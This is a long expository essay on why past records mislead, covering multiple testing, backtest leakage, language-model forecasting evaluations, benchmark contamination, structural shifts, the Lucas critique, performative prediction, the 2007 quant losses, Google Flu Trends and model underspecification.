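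The two corrections can give different results. If 100 independent strategies have no skill, the chance that the best of them reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years is about 4%. A test like White's would therefore reject luck as the explanation at the usual 5% level, yet the deflated ratio is 0.79, far below 0.95. The deflated ratio is stricter because it uses the standard error of a single strategy's ratio, about 0.45. The best ratio among 100 varies much less from one search to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.19.

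A third method estimates how often picking the past winner turns out to be a bad choice. Bailey and colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the best strategy in-sample ranks below the median strategy out-of-sample. fynance's *pbo*, another page of documentation, sets out how to estimate it:

1. Collect the returns of every strategy tried, period by period.
2. Cut the history into an even number of consecutive blocks, 16 by default.
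3. Treat half of the blocks as in-sample data, find the strategy that did best on them, and see how it ranks among all the strategies on the other half.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.

The estimate is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median. The following example has three strategies and four blocks, and uses total returns instead of Sharpe ratios to keep the arithmetic simple.

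| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 5% | −6% | −4% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks. Strategy A wins on blocks 1 and 2 and on blocks 1 and 4, but both times it comes last on the remaining blocks. Strategy C wins on blocks 3 and 4 and comes last on blocks 1 and 2. Strategy B wins the other three splits and never comes last on the remaining blocks. The winner falls below the median in three of six splits, which gives an estimated probability of 0.5, compared with one in three for a strategy picked at random.

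This probability describes the selection process, so a high value doesn't mean the chosen strategy is bad. Strategy B is a reasonable choice here. The method also tends to give high values when strategies have similar total returns, because one that does unusually well in half of the blocks must do badly in the rest. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, recommends rejecting a backtest if the probability exceeds 0.05, and credits that threshold to Bailey and colleagues.

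All of these corrections depend on researchers reporting their search honestly. The minimum backtest length and the deflated ratio require the number of trials, while the reality check and the probability of overfitting require the returns of every trial. Bailey and colleagues note that researchers almost never report the number of trials behind a published backtest. Even a researcher who recorded every trial would not know how many other people had tried similar ideas on the same prices.

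### Why reusing a test set did little harm on Kaggle

Search does not seem to inflate every record this much. Entrants in Kaggle's machine-learning contests submit many versions of their models. During a contest, Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test data and shows the result on a public leaderboard, so entrants can adjust their models to it. Kaggle uses a separate part once, at the end, to decide the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

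The formula for the expected best helps explain the difference from finance. Picking the best of N equally good candidates inflates its score by roughly the standard error of one score, multiplied by the same bracket as before. A classifier that gets 90% of 10,000 test cases right has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Even if their errors were independent, the best of 1,000 such classifiers would score only about one point too high on average. In practice, models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, which reduces the inflation further. For trading strategies with five years of data, the standard error is 0.45 and the best of 1,000 has an expected ratio of 1.46. That is nearly three times the standard deviation of 0.5 that the earlier shrinkage example assumed for strategies' true ratios.

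A contest with only 100 test cases would have the same problem as finance. The standard error would be 3 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers could look almost 10 points better than it was. Organisers can usually avoid this by collecting more cases, but a trading researcher needs twenty years of data to halve the standard error of a five-year record.

The Kaggle result is good evidence that repeated testing need not inflate a record much when test sets are large and scores have little noise. It doesn't show that the winning models worked well on data from other sources, because the two parts of the test data usually came from the same source. It also provides no evidence about leakage, which a larger test set cannot reduce.

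### Leakage in trading backtests

Training a strategy on earlier years and testing it on later ones, as many researchers do to guard against leakage, is not enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Alpha Disappears* by adding one leak at a time to an otherwise sound backtest. They used daily data from 2010 to 2024 on 439 large US companies and 186 Chinese ones, and tested six kinds of model on each year from 2016 onwards. In the sound version, the model ranks the shares after the market closes and buys the top tenth at the next day's opening price. Each leaky version changes one rule and keeps the same shares, models, dates and trading costs.

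The table shows how much each leak added to the Sharpe ratio of ridge regression, a simple linear model, when it forecast five-day returns. Without leaks, the ratio was 0.68 in the US and 0.84 in China.

| Leak | Added in the US | Added in China |
|---|---|---|
| Moving averages that include the next three days | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Buying at the opening price with data from the whole day | +21.65 | +26.16 |
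| Scaling the inputs with statistics from the full period | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Estimating links between shares partly from later returns | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Buying at the same closing price used for the decision | −0.03 | −0.16 |

Two of the leaks made a modest strategy look impossibly good, and the other three made almost no difference. The pattern was similar for the other models that learn from data. A fixed rule that bought recent winners didn't use the leaky averages, so it gained nothing from them, but its ratio rose by 5 to 6 when it could buy at the opening price after seeing the day's results. As a check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the later part of each day's data with values already available at the opening. In the 2024 test, this lowered the leaky ridge model's ratio by 35 in the US and by 20 in China.

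Small leaks are harder to detect than one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 20, which no real strategy achieves. One model used links between US shares to forecast returns over 20 days. Estimating those links partly from later returns raised its Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.83. Some of the increase may be chance, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a genuine improvement.

Zhang and colleagues did not test combinations of leaks or leaks in the choice of shares, such as leaving out companies that later failed. Databases can also contain leaks before anyone writes a trading rule. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings, and many databases no longer carry the original figures. A strategy tested on the revised figures would avoid Enron's shares because of information no investor had at the time.

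### Language models that forecast the past

Researchers can test how well a language model forecasts by asking it about unresolved questions and waiting for the outcomes. Since this can take months or years, they often ask about past events instead and instruct the model to answer as of an earlier date. The outcome may already be in the model's training text, or the model may find it if it can search the web. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined several published tests of this kind in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and also found less obvious leaks.

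The choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer a tester could have confirmed by 2025 is no. A model that works out when the test is taking place can answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues were of this kind, and at least 10% in a later dataset by Tao and colleagues.

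Questions that researchers generate from old news articles can also reveal their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question asked whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by using such clues.

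Restricting web searches to old pages does not reliably keep out later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo with dates limited to January–September 2024. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Even when the pages are old, the ranking of results can leak information, because the search engine uses present-day software. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

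Training cutoffs, the dates after which a model supposedly has no data, are also approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of its model GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since in October the press had already discussed a November meeting.

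Even without leaks, a comparison with human forecasters can be circular. Many test questions come from forecasting websites, so a model may find the human forecasts online and copy them. Choosing the best of many models is also a form of search, and it can select a model that was merely lucky. If most questions about 2025 depend on the 2024 US presidential election, a model that treats one result as certain has about an even chance of doing extremely well. Thousands of such questions may contain little more independent information than a handful.

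Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower the published scores. The 3.8% of questions that reveal their own answers are too few to explain a large advantage by themselves. The evidence shows that the tests were open to leakage, but not how much leakage affected the scores.

### Measuring the effect of leakage

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the scores are much better on the earlier questions, researchers suspect that the training data contained the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. It scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the training data could not have contained them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier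 of these questions, by as much as 0.061 in squared error relative to human forecasters. The models' background information was more current for the months just after their cutoffs and then went out of date.

Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, no matter how many questions there are, so measuring leakage requires further information. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, assuming that background knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes.

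Their analysis also explains why a faint memory of an outcome can inflate a score a great deal. Let h be the probability that the model would have given honestly, Y the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), and w the weight that the leaked information receives. The model's forecast is then

P = (1 − w)h + wY.

If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)². For an event that happened, a forecast of 40% without the leak would have a squared error of 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the squared error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that perfect recall of the outcome would bring. The gain is largest on questions where the forecast without the leak would have been furthest off.

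To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They gave two copies of a language model further training on the same 95 million tokens of text (tokens are words or parts of words), including invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. The stories stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The first copy had no advantage on questions with no planted stories. One story per question lowered its squared error by about 0.01, 16 stories by about 0.04, and 64 stories by 0.063. With 64 stories, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

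Results for commercial models were mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models that had later cutoffs, and none of the four showed a significant drop at its own cutoff. However, the test could only detect drops of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so it could have missed leakage as large as the heaviest dose in the experiment. A different comparison, which used forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes existed, found a drop of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This finding depends on just 60 questions from before the cutoff, and it assumes that OpenAI's published cutoff is correct to within about a month.

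*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared backtests directly with live forecasts of company results and share prices. It divided the tasks into events from before a model's cutoff, events after the cutoff with known outcomes, and events that had not yet happened. Scores were higher before the cutoff in 25 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three kinds of task in each of China, the US and Hong Kong. The largest gaps, between 0.35 and 0.45, were in predicting Chinese companies' financial figures. Gaps on the other two tasks in China were below 0.13. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some outcomes. That is plausible for published accounts, but Zhang and Stadie's objection applies here too. The two periods were also more than a year apart, so the later tasks may have been harder.

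Their comparison of resolved and live events is more informative, because neither group could have been in the training data. When the models could search the web freely, their scores on resolved and live US events differed by an average of 0.120 across nine comparisons. Checking the dates and archived versions of pages reduced the gap to 0.062. When another language model also removed anything that might contain later information, the gap fell to 0.029. The periods were only a week long, so changes in the market probably explain little of the original gap, and most of it looks like leakage through search. However, the filter also rejected pages whose dates were merely unclear, so some of the reduction may come from losing useful evidence, which would also lower the scores on resolved events.

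### Contaminated benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks have the same fault when their questions or answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had trained pairs of models, adding benchmark questions to the training text of one model in each pair. Accuracy on a question rose by about 21 percentage points when it was included 16 times, and by about 40 points when it was included 256 times. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known publication dates, they found that the success rates of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by 9.0 and 9.5 points at the models' own training cutoffs, with no significant drop at the other dates tested.

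In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks from real software projects, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had been trained on some of its problems, which would make their scores too high. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make the scores too low. A model that has memorised the official solution may still pass such a test, so passing it may be a better sign of contamination than of skill.

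## The case that the conditions behind the record do not last

Even if a researcher removed every leak and counted every trial, the record would be accurate only about the past. Some critics accept that a strategy really earned its returns, or that a model really predicted well, but argue that the causes of this success were temporary. In the earlier notation, B equals P, so the whole shortfall is P − F.

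The conditions a strategy relies on can change because of outside events, such as a war or a new law, or because of the strategy itself. When many investors trade on the same pattern, their trades move prices and can destroy the pattern. Unlike outside changes, this effect grows as more money follows the strategy, so a strategy can pass a live trial with a little money and fail when its owner invests a lot or others copy it.

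### Location shifts

Much of the theory of outside change comes from economic forecasting. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) assume that economists' models are always wrong in some way and that economies sometimes shift, often without warning. A location shift is a lasting change in the average level of a series. An imperfect model's errors can stay about the same size as long as the process behind the data doesn't change, but after a location shift they can become large and all fall in the same direction.

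Suppose a series has had a mean of 2 for many years, and in period 3 the mean jumps to 5 and stays there. The table compares a model that always forecasts the old mean with a "no-change" forecast, which repeats the latest value. It leaves out random noise.

| Period | Actual value | Old-mean forecast | Error | No-change forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
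| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Both forecasts miss the jump, as any method would unless someone had predicted it. The no-change forecast is wrong only in that period, but the old-mean forecast is wrong in every later period too.

Many economic models use equilibrium correction, which means they forecast that a variable will return part of the way to its long-run level. Hendry (2005) warns that after the long-run level shifts, these forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. Suppose a series closes half of the gap to its mean in each period. After the mean rises from 2 to 5, the series climbs from 2 to 3.5, then to 4.25 and 4.63. A model with the correct speed of adjustment but the old mean forecasts a fall from 3.5 to 2.75, but the series rises to 4.25. The model's error is 1.5 in every period, however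 close the series gets to 5. A no-change forecast, which uses the current value as the prediction for the next period, has errors that keep shrinking, from 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.38.

The no-change forecast is less accurate than forecasting the true mean when nothing shifts. If the series varies independently around its mean with variance σ², forecasting the true mean has an expected squared error of σ². Repeating the latest value has an expected squared error of 2σ², because it carries the last period's noise into the forecast. If σ = 1 and the mean jumps once from 2 to 5 during twenty periods, the no-change forecast has a lower expected total squared error than always forecasting 2, provided the new mean applies in at least four of the periods. Hendry describes the same trade-off in forecasts based on recent changes in a series, which succeed because they reduce bias after a shift, though they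 increase the variance of the errors. This may be one reason simple extrapolation did so well in the early Makridakis competitions. Forecasters use tests for breaks and rules for discarding old data to try to get both low variance when nothing shifts and low bias after a shift.

### Animals and democracies

A location shift makes a forecast less accurate, but some changes make a formerly useful rule harmful. Natural selection favours animals that respond to cues which helped their ancestors survive. *Ecological and Evolutionary Traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where a sudden change in the environment, usually caused by people, makes a once reliable cue lead animals to a harmful choice. Sea turtles, for example, hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. That is the sea on a dark beach, but it is often inland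 on a beach with hotels and street lamps, which is an example of concept shift. A hatchling on a lit beach might do better crawling in a random direction than following the rule, even though it worked for millions of years.

Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that industrialisation may have been one cause of democracy's spread over the last few centuries, and that automation could reverse its effect. Simply extrapolating the trend would miss this possibility. If machines make most people's labour less valuable, people have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and elites have less reason to accept democracy. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the standard form of government again. The large number of democracies today is weak evidence against this prediction, because nearly all of them have existed under the same industrial conditions. Another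 fifty years of democracy under those conditions would be weak evidence for the same reason.

The main objection is that industrialisation may not have caused democracy. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether economic development leads to democracy, and if democracy has older causes, it could outlast the industrial economy. The magazine Diplomacy and Commerce describes work by the political scientist David Stasavage, who finds government by consultation and consent in many early civilisations, including ancient Mesopotamia and pre-colonial Africa. This shows that some forms of democracy can exist without industrialisation. But such consultation differs from national elections in which nearly every adult can vote, and Garfinkel could still be right about those.

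### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic account of self-caused change in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), using the Phillips curve as one example. In 1958, A. W. Phillips reported that over almost a century in Britain, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar relationship between unemployment and price inflation, and some concluded that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. US figures fitted this idea between 1964 and 1969, when unemployment fell from 5.2% to 3.5% and inflation rose from 1.3% to 5.5%. By 1975, however, both were higher than in 1969, with unemployment at 8.5% and inflation at 9.1%.

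A simple model shows how using the curve could destroy it. Suppose that, in percentage points,

inflation = expected inflation − (unemployment − 5).

As long as people expect inflation of 2%, the data lie on the line inflation = 7 − unemployment. A government that sees this line might aim for 4% unemployment and accept 3% inflation. This works in the first year. Workers and firms then come to expect 3% inflation and allow for it in wages and prices, so keeping unemployment at 4% takes 4% inflation in the second year and 5% in the third. If the government then holds inflation at 5%, people come to expect it and unemployment returns to its original 5%, with inflation at 5% instead of 2%. The old data were accurate, but they came from a period when people had no reason to expect such a policy.

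Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already made this argument about the Phillips curve in the late 1960s, and Lucas generalised it. People's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Lucas accepted that the economic models of the time could make good short-term forecasts, but he objected to using them to predict the effects of untried policies.

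The 1970s are imperfect evidence for the critique because the steep rise in oil prices in 1973–74 could have raised both inflation and unemployment even if expectations had not changed. The critique also doesn't establish how large the effect will be. A small policy change of a kind people have seen before may hardly alter their expectations.

### Models that change their own data

The same problem arises in machine learning when people act on a model's predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Traffic forecasts influence which roads drivers choose, and crime forecasts influence where police patrol.

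Let θ stand for a model's adjustable parameters. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using model θ, and they judge the model by its average loss on that distribution:

performative risk(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain. The bank collects new cases under the current model, fits the next model to them and repeats. This process may settle at a stable point, a model that is already the best fit to the data that result from using it, so further retraining leaves it unchanged.

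One of Perdomo and colleagues' simplest examples can be adapted to the bank. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers default 70% and 30% of the time when both pay the same interest. When the bank instead sets interest according to its forecasts, each group's default rate is further from 50% than it was at equal interest, by a quarter of the distance between the forecast and 50%. If the bank forecasts 70% for the riskier group, 75% of them default. It retrains and forecasts 75%, and 76.25% default. Each retraining closes three-quarters of the remaining gap, so the forecasts soon settle at about 76.7%, where they are correct.

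Here the live results look better than the record. The expected squared error is 0.21 on the original data and falls to 0.19 as soon as the bank uses its first model, because higher interest makes the risky group's defaults more predictable. It is 0.179 at the stable point. The error is lowest, at 0.170, when the bank forecasts a 90% default rate for the risky group, even though only 80% of them would then default. The bank can therefore reduce its error by exaggerating the risk and driving more customers into default.

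Retraining doesn't always settle down. Imagine a city with a bridge and a tunnel, where every driver avoids whichever the morning forecast says will be congested. If the forecaster learns only from the previous day, the forecast switches between the two every day and is always wrong. The general condition for avoiding this depends on three quantities:

- ε limits how strongly the data depend on the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data changes by at most ε times that distance. The change in the distribution is measured by how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one.
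- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining never converges in some cases. The proof also assumes that a model produces the same distribution whenever it is used, which rules out outside change and lasting effects of earlier models.

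A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point lies near the model with the lowest performative risk if there is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with squared loss in which that limit doesn't hold and the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best model. In another of its examples, retraining converges to the worst model available. So a bank can't conclude that its model is the best it could use just because the model no longer changes from one year to the next.

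People may also respond to a model deliberately. Loan applicants who know that the number of open credit lines affects their score may close some without becoming more likely to repay. The number then predicts repayment less well for new applicants than it did in the bank's old data. Perdomo and colleagues show that their condition covers this case too, so retraining can catch up with the applicants if their behaviour doesn't depend too strongly on the model.

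### When a small footprint makes a historical test adequate

In many cases the feedback is too weak to matter. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, derives a limit on how far it can make a historical test wrong. He compares a forecaster's average loss when nobody acts on its forecasts with its loss when someone does, and calls the difference the feedback gap. For a single forecasting step,

|feedback gap| ≤ L × average of (κ × size of the action).

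L is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit, and κ is the most that one unit of action, such as a million dollars of trading, can shift the distribution of the next outcome. For absolute error, L is 1. Suppose each million dollars traded shifts the next day's return by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the model's average error on historical data is 1 point. If the model trades $2 million a day, the feedback gap is at most 0.02 points, too small for feedback to undermine the historical test. At $200 million a day, the gap could reach 2 points, twice the error measured in the test.

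The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so a simple rule that controls a lot of money can have a larger gap than an elaborate one that controls little. The bound doesn't cover outside change or feedback that builds up over many steps. It also requires a value for κ, which Schmitt proves can't in general be estimated from past prices alone. If nobody was trading on the forecasts during the historical period, the same prices are consistent with such trading having an effect of any size. One way to measure the effect is to randomly vary the size or timing of some real trades.

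The footprint must include everyone who trades on the same forecasts. Schmitt illustrates this crowding with a signal H that predicts a return of H plus noise. One forecaster predicts H, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of H. Traders who act on a forecast push the later return in the opposite direction, by 1.35 times the forecast times the level of adoption. The table gives each forecaster's expected squared error when traders adopt its forecasts.

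| Adoption | Full forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The full forecast is much better on historical data, where adoption is zero, but the cautious one is better once adoption exceeds 0.44. In this example, the best performer on old data is no longer the best choice once adoption passes that level. Schmitt chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't evidence of how common such reversals are in real markets. But crowding is one of the usual explanations for why trading strategies earn less after researchers publish them.

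### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost money. These funds used computer models to buy hundreds of stocks and sell hundreds of others short in equal amounts, so that market-wide movements would cancel out. Many of them lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, even though the S&P 500 rose on those days. By the following week, the press was reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

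Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of a similar kind. Each day, it buys US shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. It makes money when the previous day's moves reverse. Its average return, before trading costs, was 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.15% in 2006. Trading thousands of shares a day would have cost too much for anyone to earn the early returns, but fund managers had noticed a similar decline. Khandani and Lo attribute it partly to competition from other funds, a self-caused change, and partly to outside changes such as calmer markets and new trading rules.

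As returns fell, funds borrowed more to keep up the profits their investors expected. To match its 1998 return in 2006, the simulated strategy would have needed positions worth almost eight times its capital, compared with twice in 1998. Borrowing on this scale also multiplied losses.

| Date in August 2007 | Return with positions of twice capital | Return with positions of eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
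| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The version with more borrowing lost about a quarter of its capital in the three days ending Thursday. A fund that kept all its positions would have recovered most of that loss on Friday, but many funds had already sold.

Khandani and Lo suggest that the trouble began outside this kind of trading. A large fund or trading desk with several strategies had probably lost money on American mortgages and needed cash, so it quickly closed its share positions, which were easy to sell. Its trades moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits or their lenders' limits and closed positions too, causing further losses. Many of the funds held similar positions because they had used similar methods on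 the same historical data.

The rebound on Friday is good evidence for this account, since a permanent loss of predictive power would not reverse in a day. The comparison with August 1998 also supports it, because the same simulated strategy was hardly affected when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses. Khandani and Lo think that fewer firms then combined bond trading with this kind of share trading, and that the share strategies used less money and less borrowing.

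In a later study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated several other strategies and found that the disruption began in July and lasted until the end of the year. They also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began to withdraw on 8 August. The recovery was therefore less complete than Friday's prices suggested. In both studies they infer the cause from simulations, and they call their conclusions in the 2007 paper tentative.

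The funds that lost money in August 2007 mainly caused the change in conditions themselves, though an outside event triggered it. Khandani and Lo use an imagined example to show how little such losses need depend on a strategy's merits. Several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund suddenly closes its positions, the others lose money, whatever the strategy normally earns. A fund that measured only the effect of its own trades could have concluded that the effect was small and missed the danger from all the funds' combined positions.

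### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, usually arrived about two weeks late. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) examined why the estimates from Google Flu Trends went wrong in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

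Google's engineers built the first version of Google Flu Trends by comparing 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms were likely to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. The engineers removed some obvious cases, such as searches about high-school basketball, but Lazer and colleagues describe the first version as partly a detector of winter. The search for matching terms probably inflated its record, and the problem became clear in 2009, when the system missed an influenza pandemic that began outside the usual flu season.

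Google updated the model later in 2009, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. The model's average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple forecast from older CDC data and the time of year. Combining the model with the CDC data reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information.

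Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause of the flu model's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in illness. Searches about flu treatments and about how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. Press coverage of a bad flu season may have contributed, but the errors lasted more than two years, and earlier flu scares hadn't had the same effect. The evidence is indirect, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms.

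The flu model was subject to outside change. Google altered its search engine for commercial reasons and would presumably have done so even if nobody had used the flu estimates. The result resembled a location shift, because the errors stayed in the same direction for months and each week's error helped to predict the next. Regularly adjusting the estimates to the latest CDC figures would have removed much of the error. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues add that these problems aren't inherent in all projects that use large collections of online data.

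### Naming the condition in advance

People can use this view to excuse any failure, because something has always changed. In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution with the estimated standard deviation, the chance of such a loss on any given day would be about one in 10¹³⁷. A wrong estimate of risk is a far more likely explanation. Khandani and Lo call it disingenuous to say that a strategy succeeds except during events like these, since a sound strategy has to allow for the risk of ruin.

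A claim that conditions have changed is more convincing if someone named the condition beforehand and said how to measure it. A fund could have stated in 2006 that its profits depended on few others holding the same positions, and set a level of crowding at which it would reduce its positions. Exact figures on crowding were not public, but the returns of such strategies had been falling for years while the money invested in them grew. Google could have stated that its flu estimates depended on stable search habits, and checked the estimates against each new CDC figure. Garfinkel does name a condition in advance, the economic value of most people's labour. If automation greatly reduced that value and democracies still lasted, his explanation would lose much of its support.

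Naming the condition a strategy depends on also helps to tell whether a later failure came from changed conditions or an inflated record. If the strategy fails while the condition its owner named still holds, the owner can't blame a change in that condition, and it becomes more likely that the record was inflated from the start.

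## The case that the record cannot show the failures that matter

An owner often can't learn from the record which condition a strategy depends on. Some critics make this their main objection, arguing that even if a record isn't inflated and conditions don't change, it may contain almost no information about the failures people most want to avoid.

Bayes' theorem makes the objection precise. When someone compares two hypotheses about a system, such as that it is safe and that it is dangerous, the record changes the odds between them as follows:

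new odds = old odds × (probability of the record if safe / probability of the record if dangerous).

If a safe and a dangerous system would behave identically in every situation tested, the fraction is exactly 1, and even a very long record doesn't change the odds. If the dangerous system would fail on rare occasions, the fraction is slightly above 1, and only a very long clean record changes the odds much.

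### Models with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated epidemic as a simple example. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. The later course of the epidemic depends on R = βD, the average number of people each early case infects. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. The following epidemics all grow at 0.2 per day at first.

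| Days infectious (D) | Infection rate (β) | R | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5 | 48% |

Even with the correct model and perfect data from the first weeks, a forecaster couldn't tell which of these was coming. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D the fitting program happened to start from. A study of how long patients stay infectious would settle the question, but its data would come from outside the record.

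Underspecification means that many models score equally on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for it in larger systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the model's initial parameters. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier that had first learned from another 300 million images. They then ran stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses, on distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a separate set that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

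| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

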